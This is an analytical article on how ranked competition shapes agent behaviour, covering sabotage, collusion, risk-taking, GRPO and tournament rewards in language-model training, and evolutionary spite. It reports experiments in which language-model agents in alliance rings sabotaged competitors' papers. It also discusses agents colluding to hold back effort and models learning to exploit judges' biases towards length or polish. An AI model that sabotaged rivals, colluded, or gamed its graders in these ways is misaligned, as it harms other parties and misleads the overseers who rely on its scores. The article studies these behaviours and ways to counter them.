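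Sabotage can push a competitor's paper below the cutoff, but the freed place usually goes to an author other than the saboteur. If 70 rejected papers have an equal chance of taking it and one belongs to the saboteur, the expected gain is 1/70 of an acceptance. When every author may submit the same number of papers, agents that maximise their own acceptances sabotage 10% of the time, and the total value of accepted papers falls by 1.5%. When an author's past scores determine how many papers it may submit, a low score also limits how many a competitor can submit later. Sabotage then rises to 61%, and the loss of value to 13.5%.

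Sabotage is more attractive to agents who have allies. If five reviewers count each other's acceptances as their own and each has one of the 70 rejected papers, an act of sabotage is worth 5/70 of an acceptance to each of them instead of 1/70, at the same risk.

Li and colleagues also let language models make the decisions, in one area of 50 agents with two rings of five. Under equal submission limits, agents run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their chances to sabotage outsiders if they belonged to a ring and 12% if they didn't. Ring members told to count only their own papers still took 39% of these chances. Payoff-maximising agents with that goal showed no effect of membership, so the incentive doesn't explain the remaining gap, though the prompt still described the members as an alliance. The gap was smaller with a second model, Qwen3.7-Flash, at 26% against 15%. The value of accepted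 papers did not fall in the DeepSeek runs that allowed sabotage, possibly because authors submitted more often, choosing to submit nothing in 7% of decisions instead of 13%.

Members of a ring can also raise their ranks by giving each other top scores. If the organiser assigns reviewers at random, a larger pool makes it less likely that an ally reviews a member's paper. With 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 gets only 0.24% of its papers accepted through such scores. If reviewers can bid for papers and the organiser grants 30% of allies' bids, the ring gets 71% of its papers accepted this way. Each paper then has a more than 99% chance of being reviewed by at least one of the member's 19 allies, however large the pool is. To keep that chance below 10%, the organiser would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of such bids. A benchmark in which models grade each other's answers would need similar care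 in assigning graders.

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which sabotage decreased when the victim could see who was responsible. Victims who know who sabotaged them can retaliate. But agents that can see and punish each other's actions can also enforce an agreement to do less work.

### Holding back together

If two equal agents reduce their efforts by the same amount, each still wins half the time and saves effort. In the standard Tullock contest for a prize of 100, each exerts 25 units in equilibrium and earns 50 − 25 = 25. If both exerted 5, each would earn 45. An agreement to do so would fail in a single round, because either agent could respond to the other's effort of 5 by exerting about 17.4, which would maximize its earnings at about 60.3 and let it win 78% of the time.

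Repetition can sustain the agreement. Suppose the contest has no known last round, the agents see each other's effort after every round, and any breach leads both to exert 25 from then on. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, allowing for the chance that no next round takes place. A breach gains 60.3 − 45 = 15.3 once and costs 45 − 25 = 20 in every later round, a loss worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today. The agents keep to the agreement if this loss is at least 15.3, which requires

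δ ≥ (60.3 − 45)/(60.3 − 25) ≈ 0.43.

An agent that values all rounds equally would therefore hold back if another round were at least 43% likely. Agreements on lower effort require agents to put more weight on the future. For an agreed effort x below 25, the minimum δ is 2(5 − √x)/(15 − √x).

| Agreed effort | Each agent's payoff | Payoff from the best breach | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 0.18 |
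| 5 | 45 | 60.3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |

Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups because each member gets a smaller share of the prize by holding back but could take nearly all of it by cheating. For n equal agents that reduce their efforts almost to zero, the minimum δ needed to sustain restraint is n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two agents and 0.91 for ten.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If an agent can cheat for two rounds before its rival responds, the minimum for an agreed effort of 5 rises from 0.43 to 0.66, and if it can cheat for five rounds, to 0.85. Cheating is slow to detect from rankings alone, because an agent that keeps the agreement loses half the time against an honest partner and 78% of the time against a cheat, so a single loss is weak evidence of cheating. If both agents know which round is the last, the agreement fails. Neither has a reason to hold back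 in the final round, so neither can threaten to punish a breach in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The calculation also assumes that agents lose something by exerting effort, which is often untrue of a deployed model, and that they remember earlier rounds. A model that starts every task with no record of past contests can't punish other agents for what they did in them. Developers meet both conditions more easily than models do.

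Policies can learn restraint during training without planning it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

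#### Fruit pickers under relative pay

The best-known evidence of joint restraint in a workplace comes from the fruit farm that gave up competitive pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, tracked 142 pickers on 22 of the British farm's fields for 108 days in 2002. For the first 54 days, the farm divided a target hourly wage by the average number of kilograms picked per hour in the field, and paid each worker that rate per kilogram. A worker who picked 20% more than average earned 20% more than the target wage, but if everyone doubled their picking, nobody earned more. Managers chose the scheme because it removed the effect of weather and field conditions, the shared noise that makes comparison attractive.

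The managers thought productivity was too low, so for the remaining 54 days they paid a rate per kilogram fixed in advance. They announced the change on the day it began and kept the tasks, technology and management the same. The average worker's productivity rose by at least 50%, with no loss of quality. All the workers switched on the same day, so no group stayed on relative pay for comparison, but the study followed the same people throughout and controlled for changes in conditions.

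Self-interest alone would have produced a much smaller difference. Under relative pay, a selfish worker slows down a little because picking faster slightly lowers the rate for everyone, including that worker. In the study's model, with N identical workers, this multiplies effort by √(1 − 1/N), a reduction of about 1% in a group of 40. Workers who cared about each other's pay as much as their own would have picked even less than the real workers did. The data fit workers who gave their own benefit about twice the weight of everyone else's. Under relative pay, workers also put in less effort when more of their friends worked alongside them, particularly in small groups, but friends made no difference under the fixed rate.

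The published version, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005), tests whether kindness or an informal agreement explains that pattern by looking at whether workers could observe each other. They held back only when they could monitor others and be monitored themselves. Pure altruism can't be the reason, because workers who simply cared about their colleagues would have held back unseen as well. Monitoring lets workers notice and punish anyone who picks too fast, as the repeated contest requires.

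#### Breaking up restraint

The farm ended the problem by dropping the comparison. A designer who wants to keep a ranking can instead make it harder to detect when someone breaks the agreement. Idowu and colleagues point to sealed-bid auctions, in which a cartel member can undercut the others without being caught immediately. AI agents would likewise find it harder to keep holding back effort together if they could not see each other's token use or interim scores. Changing their opponents often would also give them fewer chances to punish an agent that broke the agreement.

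Another remedy is to admit an outsider. If two agents agree to limit their effort to 5 units each and a third enters the contest outside the agreement, the third earns the most by putting in 21.6 units. The first two then earn 10.8 each, less than the 11.1 that each of three equal agents earns in equilibrium. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012.

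Punishing collusion directly is harder with AI agents than with firms. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward or restrict a model's tools, but must first determine whether two agents agreed to make little effort or just happened to. A developer can also evade a ban by releasing a slightly altered copy of the model under a new name.

### Taking more risk

A prize for first place rewards an agent for the chance of an exceptional result, even if its average result gets worse. Suppose ten agents compete and each can choose between two methods:

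| Method | Possible scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70 every time | 70 |
| Risky | 90 with probability 20%, 40 with probability 80% | 50 |

If everyone plays safe, all ten agents tie and each has a 10% chance of winning the random tie-break. An agent that switches to the risky method wins 20% of the time, which doubles its chance but lowers its average score by 20 points. The others can switch too, but if nine agents gambled, the tenth could play safe and win whenever they all failed, which happens 13% of the time. In equilibrium, each agent gambles about 90% of the time and the average score falls to 52.

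Whether this gambling is bad depends on what the designer wants. In that equilibrium, at least one agent scores 90 in about 86% of contests, compared with none if all play safe. Someone who needs only one proof or one drug design may prefer agents that gamble. A customer who will use the winner for everyday work cares about its average result, which can't be judged from one lucky score.

Top-only prizes encourage gambling mainly when many agents compete or when an agent is behind. In a contest between two agents, switching from the safe to the risky method would lower an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. But if the rival had already scored 80 points, the agent could beat that score only with the risky method.

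Rewarding more ranks removes the incentive to gamble in this example. If the top five of the ten agents each receive an equal prize, a safe agent among safe rivals has a 50% chance of winning one, and gambling reduces that to 20%. Averaging scores over many tasks also helps. Over 100 independent tasks, the risky method's average has a standard deviation of 2 points, so it has almost no chance of reaching 70. Averaging is much less effective when the risky method's expected score is only slightly lower than the safe one's. With the same spread but an expected score of 69, it would still beat nine safe rivals about 31% of the time over those 100 tasks. And if all 100 tasks depend on one guess, such as what a hidden grader rewards, averaging does not reduce the gamble's chance of winning.

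#### Exaggerated forecasts

In forecasting contests, an agent can take more risk by changing the probability it reports. A common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the lowest expected score, 0.21, by reporting 70%. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper because a forecaster who cares only about the expected score does best by reporting its true belief.

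Ranking can remove an agent's incentive to report its true beliefs. Suppose A and B both believe that an event is 70% likely, and the better score wins. If both report 70%, they tie and each wins half the time. If A reports 71% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it expects 70% of the time, while its expected Brier score worsens only from 0.21 to 0.2101. B then has the same reason to report 72%. If each knows what the other believes, the only stable outcome is for both to report 100%, so people reading the forecasts can't tell that the event might not happen.

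*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. It finds that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident, although a reader who understands their incentives can correct for the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules that restore the incentive to report honestly.

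More questions don't necessarily solve the problem when there are many forecasters. Suppose only first place counts, and 20 forecasters all believe that each of ten independent events is 70% likely. If all report honestly, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning. If one reports 100% for every event while the others stay honest, that forecaster wins if at least nine events happen, which has a probability of 15%. This strategy improves the forecaster's chance of winning even though it raises their expected total penalty from 2.1 to 3.

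Awarding the prize by lottery can make honest reporting the best strategy again. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) let better scores raise a forecaster's chance of the prize without guaranteeing it. With two forecasters and one event, A's chance can be one half plus half the amount by which its Brier score beats B's. A's chance then depends on its expected score, so if A believes the event is 70% likely, its best report is 70%. If B also reports 70%, reporting 100% would lower A's chance from 50% to 45.5%.

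The lottery often picks the wrong winner. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% beats one who reports 50% only 52% of the time after one event. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This method reliably identifies the best forecaster after enough events, provided that forecasters don't treat one event as evidence about another. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of events required grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. The paper also offers an alternative that selects a nearly optimal forecaster and requires a number of events that grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, but it guarantees only approximate honesty.

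## Does ranking sampled answers in training make them compete?

The contestants in the models above are separate agents, but in language model training, one model often supplies them all. It answers the same prompt several times, and the training algorithm rewards each answer by how it compares with the others. The model writes each answer without access to the rest, so it can't respond to rival answers by working harder, harming them or holding back. The comparison still affects what the model learns, because the algorithm may reward an answer in a weak group and penalize the same answer in a strong one.

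### How GRPO scores a group

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO takes five steps:

1. The model samples a group of N answers.
2. A checker or a judge gives each answer a reward, R.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, μ.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. This gives the answer's group-relative advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ.
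5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Dr. MAS* that comparing answers within a group avoids the need to estimate expected reward separately. But the method is crude because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong tool call early in a long task therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

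Suppose the model answers a math problem four times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one answer is correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
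| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

Being correct raises an answer's advantage by about the same amount however many of the other answers are correct. If the three others are all wrong, being correct raises the advantage from 0 to 1.73. If one of them is correct, it raises the advantage from −0.58 to 1, a gain of 1.58. The gain is also 1.58 if two of the others are correct, and 1.73 if all three are. The scoring looks like competition because a correct answer's advantage is smaller when more of the others are correct, and zero when all of them are.

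This gain determines the expected update. Let p be the model's chance of answering the problem correctly. Correct answers push the parameters in the direction that raises p, wrong answers push them in the opposite direction, and each push is weighted by the answer's advantage. Averaged over many groups, and ignoring the limit and the penalty in step 5, each answer contributes

(average gain from being correct) × ∇p,

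where ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. Training on the plain pass-or-fail reward would push in the same direction. The comparison therefore changes only the size of the step on each problem. With four answers the size hardly varies, but in a very large group it approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. Large groups therefore give more weight to very hard and very easy problems.

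### Rewards from tournaments

No checker can mark a travel plan or a research report as simply right or wrong, so developers often have another language model score it. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores become less informative as the trained model improves, because its answers become similar and the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose two answers differ in true quality by 0.01 and the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The better answer then gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. Training divides score differences by the group's small standard deviation, so these errors produce advantages as large as real differences in quality would.

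ArenaRL replaces the scores with a ranking. The judge compares two attempts at a time, including their reasoning and tool calls, and repeats each comparison in the opposite order to cancel any preference for the attempt shown first. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of turning these comparisons into a ranking. They trained a model with groups of eight attempts and measured how often its travel plans beat reference plans written by commercial models.

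| Format | Procedure | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Seven attempts each meet the same reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Three rounds between attempts with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two losses eliminate an attempt | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor comparisons set the seeding for a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
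| Round robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The win rate before this training was 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues adopted the seeded knockout because it almost matched the round robin with half the comparisons. Seeding keeps the best attempts from eliminating each other early.

ArenaRL converts a rank into a reward with the formula r = 1 − rank/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts and the best attempt has rank 0. It then computes advantages as GRPO does. Four ranked attempts receive rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. Their advantages are therefore about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether all four attempts are excellent or all four are terrible.

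Ranking helps a model that starts out very weak, because it still separates better attempts from worse ones when every attempt in a group fails. A pass-or-fail check gives no signal in that case. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on searches for nearby places without first showing it examples, its win rate rose from 0 to a peak of 71% after 160 steps. But ranking also gives four equally good attempts 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, in random order. A tournament therefore improves on scoring only if the judge compares attempts more reliably than it scores them.

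#### ArenaRL and ArenaFlow

In their main experiments on travel planning, Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 and started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they first fine-tuned on examples. ArenaRL had a win rate of 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO and 17.2% for GSPO, a related algorithm. On research reports, it won 64.3% of the comparisons in which it produced a valid answer, and the other two each won 25.2%. On three writing benchmarks, its average score was 80.3, against 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO.

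These gaps don't measure the effect of ranking alone, because the judge saw the whole attempt under ArenaRL but only the final answer under GRPO and GSPO. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test with Pref-GRPO, which rewards an answer for its win rate against every other answer in the group. The judge again saw only final answers, yet Pref-GRPO reached 32.2% on travel planning, about twice GRPO's 16.4%. Comparison therefore seems to account for much of ArenaRL's gain.

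ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's tournament and reward formula but also has the judge identify the steps that decided each comparison. If an attempt has a positive advantage A, a decisive step receives up to 2A, so the best of four attempts could have a step with an advantage of 2.68. This increase doesn't apply to attempts with negative advantages. The judge also writes short descriptions of successful strategies, and the system adds the most useful ones to later prompts.

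ArenaFlow reached 55.4% on travel planning, against 35.9% for ArenaRL. ArenaRL's score is lower than the earlier 41.8% because this version had no initial fine-tuning. ArenaFlow's score fell to 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps and to 41.2% without the stored strategies. With stored strategies, a winning attempt can improve the model's later attempts through their prompts, which doesn't happen in GRPO. Attempts in the same group still can't see each other.

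#### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. The model wrote eight reports per prompt, and a larger Qwen model judged them against criteria that GPT-4o had written for that prompt. In the simplest version, the reports go through a three-round knockout, with one point per win. The system can repeat the knockout with new pairings and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the best report scores 1 and the worst 0, adds 1 to the score of each report in the required format, and computes GRPO advantages from these scores.

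The baselines used the same model, data and judge, and differed only in how they turned judgments into rewards. They included GRPO with one overall score, GRPO with a score for each criterion, GDPO (another algorithm that used a score for each criterion) and win rates from comparing all 28 pairs. The results on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, were as follows:

| Reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
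|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, a score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, a score per criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The abstract gives the lead over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over comparing all pairs. GDPO scored slightly higher than that method, so the correct figure is 4.38. The tournament figure is also the best of ten settings, whose scores after 1,100 steps ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. Each setting was trained only once, so some of the lead may be luck. GDPO matched the all-pairs method without comparing reports, which suggests that careful absolute scoring can sometimes do as well as comparison.

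The knockout rewards top places more heavily than ArenaRL's formula does. If all eight reports have the right format, a single knockout always gives 3, 2, 1 and 1 points to the top four and nothing to the rest. The winner's advantage is 2.02, while ArenaRL's evenly spaced ranks would give it 1.53. This can give a risky method a higher expected reward than a safe one. Suppose seven reports use a safe method that always scores 70, and the eighth tries a risky one that scores 90 with probability 30% and 40 otherwise. The eighth report wins all three rounds 30% of the time and averages 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.875 it would average with the safe method. Under ArenaRL's formula, with a full and accurate ranking, switching to the risky method would lower its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.3.

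Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve can't reliably show whether training has converged, because the reports in each comparison change as the model changes. A single knockout among eight reports awards seven points in total, whether the reports are good or bad. The curve could therefore be flat while the model was improving rapidly, standing still or getting worse, so Yang and colleagues judged progress by outside tests.

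### Playing against a frozen copy

A ranked answer does have an opponent in a statistical sense, which is the model that produced the rest of its group. Call the current model π and an identical copy of it μ. With a complete and accurate ranking, ArenaRL's reward r is the share of the other answers that an answer beats. Those answers are independent samples from the same model, so an answer's expected reward is its chance of beating a fresh answer from μ. The standard deviation of the ranks is the same in every group, so dividing by it only rescales the reward. Each answer's expected contribution to the update is then

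(1/σ) × ∇P(π beats μ), with μ held fixed.

For a group of four, 1/σ is 2.68. The update moves the model in the direction that most improves its chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. The updated model then supplies the opponents, so they improve too.

If the copy improved along with the model during the calculation, the chance of winning would stay at one half and there would be nothing to learn. GRPO avoids this because an answer's advantage changes only the probability of that answer. The update still only resembles play against a frozen copy. The equation ignores the limit and the penalty in GRPO's last step, and a knockout only approximates a full ranking.

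Several papers connect GRPO to pairwise comparison. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that averaging an answer's pairwise scores against the rest of its group, then normalising the result, gives a GRPO advantage. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that GRPO with groups of two corresponds to pairwise comparison even when the rewards are ordinary scores. The two answers get advantages of 1 and −1 whether they score 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50.

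The copy doesn't react to what the model does, so the two can't coordinate on holding back. If the model usually gives low-effort answers, any better answer it samples gets a positive advantage.

The expected reward also doesn't depend on the size of the group, since it is always the chance of beating one fresh answer. In ArenaRL, however, the win rate on travel planning rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration, since a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent attempt. A larger group also gives a more precise estimate of each attempt's standing and provides more attempts per update. None of these explanations requires stronger competition between attempts.

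#### When the copy keeps changing

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of training for groups of two. At each step, the model learns against a fixed copy of its current version. The next step uses a new copy, so the best response also changes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes both this method and training against a fixed earlier model, which gives the learner a constant target.

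An opponent that changes during training causes little trouble if the judge's preferences are consistent, because a better answer stays better. But preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a judge usually prefers detailed answers to brief ones, cautious answers to detailed ones, and brief answers to cautious ones. A model that mostly writes brief answers will learn to write detailed ones, then cautious ones, and brief ones again, winning about half its comparisons throughout.

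Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the training converges if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is strong enough, under certain assumptions about how the model's parameters affect its behaviour. With a weaker penalty, it may be unstable. They therefore add a second penalty that keeps the model close to its own recent versions, and prove that a method of this kind converges without requiring the first penalty to be strong. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past parameters.

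### Longer and more persuasive answers

If the judge prefers long answers and there is no penalty for length, ranking encourages the model to write more. Suppose the judge prefers a long answer to an equally good short one 60% of the time. Writing the long answer then raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60% against a short answer and from 40% to 50% against a long one. The pressure to write more therefore doesn't fade as the model's answers get longer. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the pressure continues until the answers reach a length limit.

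A judge biased towards length would also encourage longer answers if it scored each one separately, so ranking isn't the cause. But a separate score can reach its maximum, after which extra length gains nothing, while a ranking has no such ceiling. A designer can limit the pressure by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. In a group of four, moving up one rank adds 0.33 to the reward before normalisation. If the penalty is 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, overtaking one rival raises the reward only if it takes fewer than about 3,300 extra tokens.

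The experiments give indirect and mixed evidence on whether this happens. On ArenaRL's research tasks, a model that used too many tokens could run out of room before finishing its answer. The model produced a valid answer in 32% of cases before reinforcement learning, 17% after GRPO, 21% after GSPO and 99% after ArenaRL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to long attempts, and argue that separate scores tend to favour length. Tournament training evidently didn't push attempts past the limit here. An attempt with no answer would probably lose its comparisons, so the limit may have discouraged long attempts. The rates don't show whether the finished answers became longer.

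Yang and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges can favour long answers, but they don't report the length of their reports. One example suggests that presentation affected the rewards. The judge gave the maximum tournament reward to one proposed research method and nothing to another for the same study. Yang and colleagues describe the loser as relevant and correctly formatted but less polished, with weaker organisation and awkward phrasing. They also note that a tournament doesn't identify factual errors or missing evidence, so a confident report with a hidden mistake could still win.

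To test whether the model had only learned to score well with its training judge, Yang and colleagues had a different Qwen model grade the reports after 600 steps. The four-knockout tournament version scored highest at 43.1, against 35.5 for comparing all pairs. The three-knockout version, which had led under the training judge, scored only 38.7, so the ranking of settings depended partly on the judge. In repeated grading, the best version led the all-pairs method by 7.6 points for insight and 6.2 for readability. Better presentation alone probably doesn't explain this lead, although two models from the same family may both give higher scores to long or confident reports. On a separate medical benchmark, the best tournament setting led the all-pairs method by only 0.9 points.

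### When different policies share a group

If answers from different models share a group, one model's improvement can change what another learns. Suppose models A and B each supply two answers to a group of four. A can use a safe method that always scores 70, or a risky one that scores 90 with probability 20% and 40 otherwise. B always scores 80. Suppose one of A's answers is safe. If the other is also safe, it beats the first half the time, with ties broken at random, and never beats B's, so on average it beats one-sixth of the other answers. If it is risky, it beats all three 20% of the time and none otherwise, an average of one-fifth. Training therefore pushes A towards the risky method, although that method's average score is 50 and the safe method's is 70. In a group containing only A's answers, the safe method would do better.

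When the models work independently and rewards are pass-or-fail, B's success rate affects the size of A's expected update but not its direction, so this problem doesn't arise. If A and B contribute equally to a very large group and A succeeds half the time, A's update has a weight of 2 when B also succeeds half the time and 2.3 when B always succeeds. But a shared mean can make individual updates much noisier.

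Feng and colleagues studied this noise in teams of agents with different roles, such as planning, searching and writing. The team makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives one reward, which GRPO compares with the mean of all the attempts. The agents are teammates, not rivals, though sharing a reward raises a separate problem of free-riding. Different agents take part in different attempts, so the team's mean can be a poor standard for judging one agent.

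Suppose a team makes 16 attempts and 14 succeed. A search agent acts once in each of four attempts, including the two that fail, perhaps because the team turns to it when an attempt is already going badly. The team's mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the search agent's advantage is 0.38 after a success and −2.65 after a failure. Its average advantage across the four attempts is −1.13, even if its work was good.

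Subtracting the wrong mean doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because a constant added to every advantage cancels out over many samples. In any single update, however, it can produce a large push. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction they find is usually small, the average squared size of agent k's update is proportional to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the steps where that agent acts. The search agent's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is also 0.5, so the expression equals 3.6. When an agent's rewards differ greatly from the team's, its updates can become large enough to destabilise training.

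Feng and colleagues therefore proposed agent-wise normalisation, which uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation. The search agent's advantages become 1 and −1, and the expression falls to 1. They tested the method on a two-agent team for mathematics and a three-agent team for search. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average accuracy over 16 attempts by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, and largely eliminated the spikes in update size.

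Even with agent-wise normalisation, B would still push A towards the risky method in the earlier example. The normalisation would compare A's rewards only with each other, but those rewards would still depend on how A ranked against B. To remove B's influence, a designer would have to rank A's answers only against each other or score them separately.

Attempts by a single model also become linked if they run at the same time on the same files or server, which breaks the assumption that samples are independent. Zhang's survey treats such links between agents as a separate difficulty in deciding which action deserves credit. Only seven of the 42 training methods it examines in detail address this difficulty.

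## What does selection on relative success favour?

GRPO and ArenaRL improve a single model by adjusting its parameters. A developer can also run several agents, copy the ones that score best and discard the rest. Something similar happens in a market when customers keep paying for some products and abandon others.

Learning and selection can favour different behaviour. Suppose agents A and B have equal scores, and A can take an action that lowers its own score by one point and B's by three. If A learns to raise its own score, it will avoid the action. But if the developer keeps whichever agent scores higher, taking the action puts A two points ahead, so A is kept. Selection can favour the action even if A has no information about the comparison, as long as copies of A behave as A did.

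### Small populations and spite

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, an agent with a different strategy (a mutant) can't spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 for infinitely large populations, where one mutant has no noticeable effect on the average payoff of the others. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite populations, where a mutant can also gain an advantage by lowering the others' average payoff.

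Under Schaffer's definition, a strategy is stable if a single mutant playing among agents that use it can't earn more than they do on average. The agents that survive therefore behave as if each were maximising its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful" and shows that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks. The word describes only their behaviour, since the agents may have no wish to harm anyone.

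Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied this definition to the contest in which effort works like lottery tickets. Suppose a mutant exerts effort m, each of the other n − 1 agents exerts x, and total effort is T = m + (n − 1)x. With a prize of V, the mutant earns Vm/T − m and each of the others earns Vx/T − x. The mutant's lead is therefore

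(m − x)(V/T − 1).

If total effort is below the value of the prize, an agent that exerts more than the others comes out ahead. If total effort is above it, an agent that exerts less comes out ahead. The only stable effort is the one at which the total equals the prize, so each agent exerts V/n. The Nash equilibrium is V(n − 1)/n², which is always lower. For a prize of 100:

| Agents | Effort in Nash equilibrium | Stable effort under selection |
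|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |

When two agents each exert 25, both earn 25. If one raises its effort to 35, its own payoff falls to 23.3, but its rival's falls to 16.7, so selection favours the change. When both exert 50, neither earns anything. If one agent then cut its effort to 40, it would earn 4.4 and its rival would earn 5.6, so selection would discard the agent that made the cut, even though the cut raised its payoff.

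In these examples, every member of the population takes part in the same contest. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) considers a population of N agents that play in separate groups of n. A mutant can harm only the n − 1 rivals in its own group, but it is compared with the whole population. The rivals' average payoff therefore has a weight of (n − 1)/(N − 1), instead of 1, in the quantity that selection maximises. For contests between two agents with a prize of 100, the stable effort falls from 50 in a population of two to 27.8 in a population of ten and 25.5 in a population of 50. A developer who selects among many agents that meet in small groups therefore creates little pressure towards spite.

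### When total effort exceeds the prize

The Tullock formula can include an exponent r, which was 1 in the examples above. Each agent's stable effort is then rV/n and total effort is rV, so total effort exceeds the value of the prize if r is above 1. Suppose r is 1.5 and two agents compete for a prize of 100. Each exerts 75 and loses 25 on average. An agent that stopped competing would raise its own payoff to zero, but its rival would win the prize for certain and earn 25, so the agent that stopped would fall behind. Agents can't lose on average in Nash equilibrium, because an agent that expected a loss would rather make no effort.

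r exceeds 1 only if a tenfold increase in effort adds more than 400 Elo points. If it adds 100 points, selection raises the combined effort of two agents from 12.5 to 25, still far below the prize of 100.

Entry costs can lead to overspending even when r is below 1. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) studies contests in which each of n potential competitors may or may not take part. When the chance of taking part is fixed, stable effort is n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort, whatever that chance is. When agents pay to enter, selection makes them enter at least as often as in Nash equilibrium and exert more effort once they enter. Spending on entry and effort together can then exceed the prize at any value of r the paper considers.

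Whether agents "overspend" depends on how one counts the prize. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, points out that an agent judged by its relative payoff gains V if it wins and falls V/(n − 1) behind the others' average if a rival wins. The difference between winning and losing is therefore nV/(n − 1), or 200 for two agents and a prize of 100. Total effort never exceeds this difference. The same behaviour would be an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize. Either way, the agents use up the same resources.

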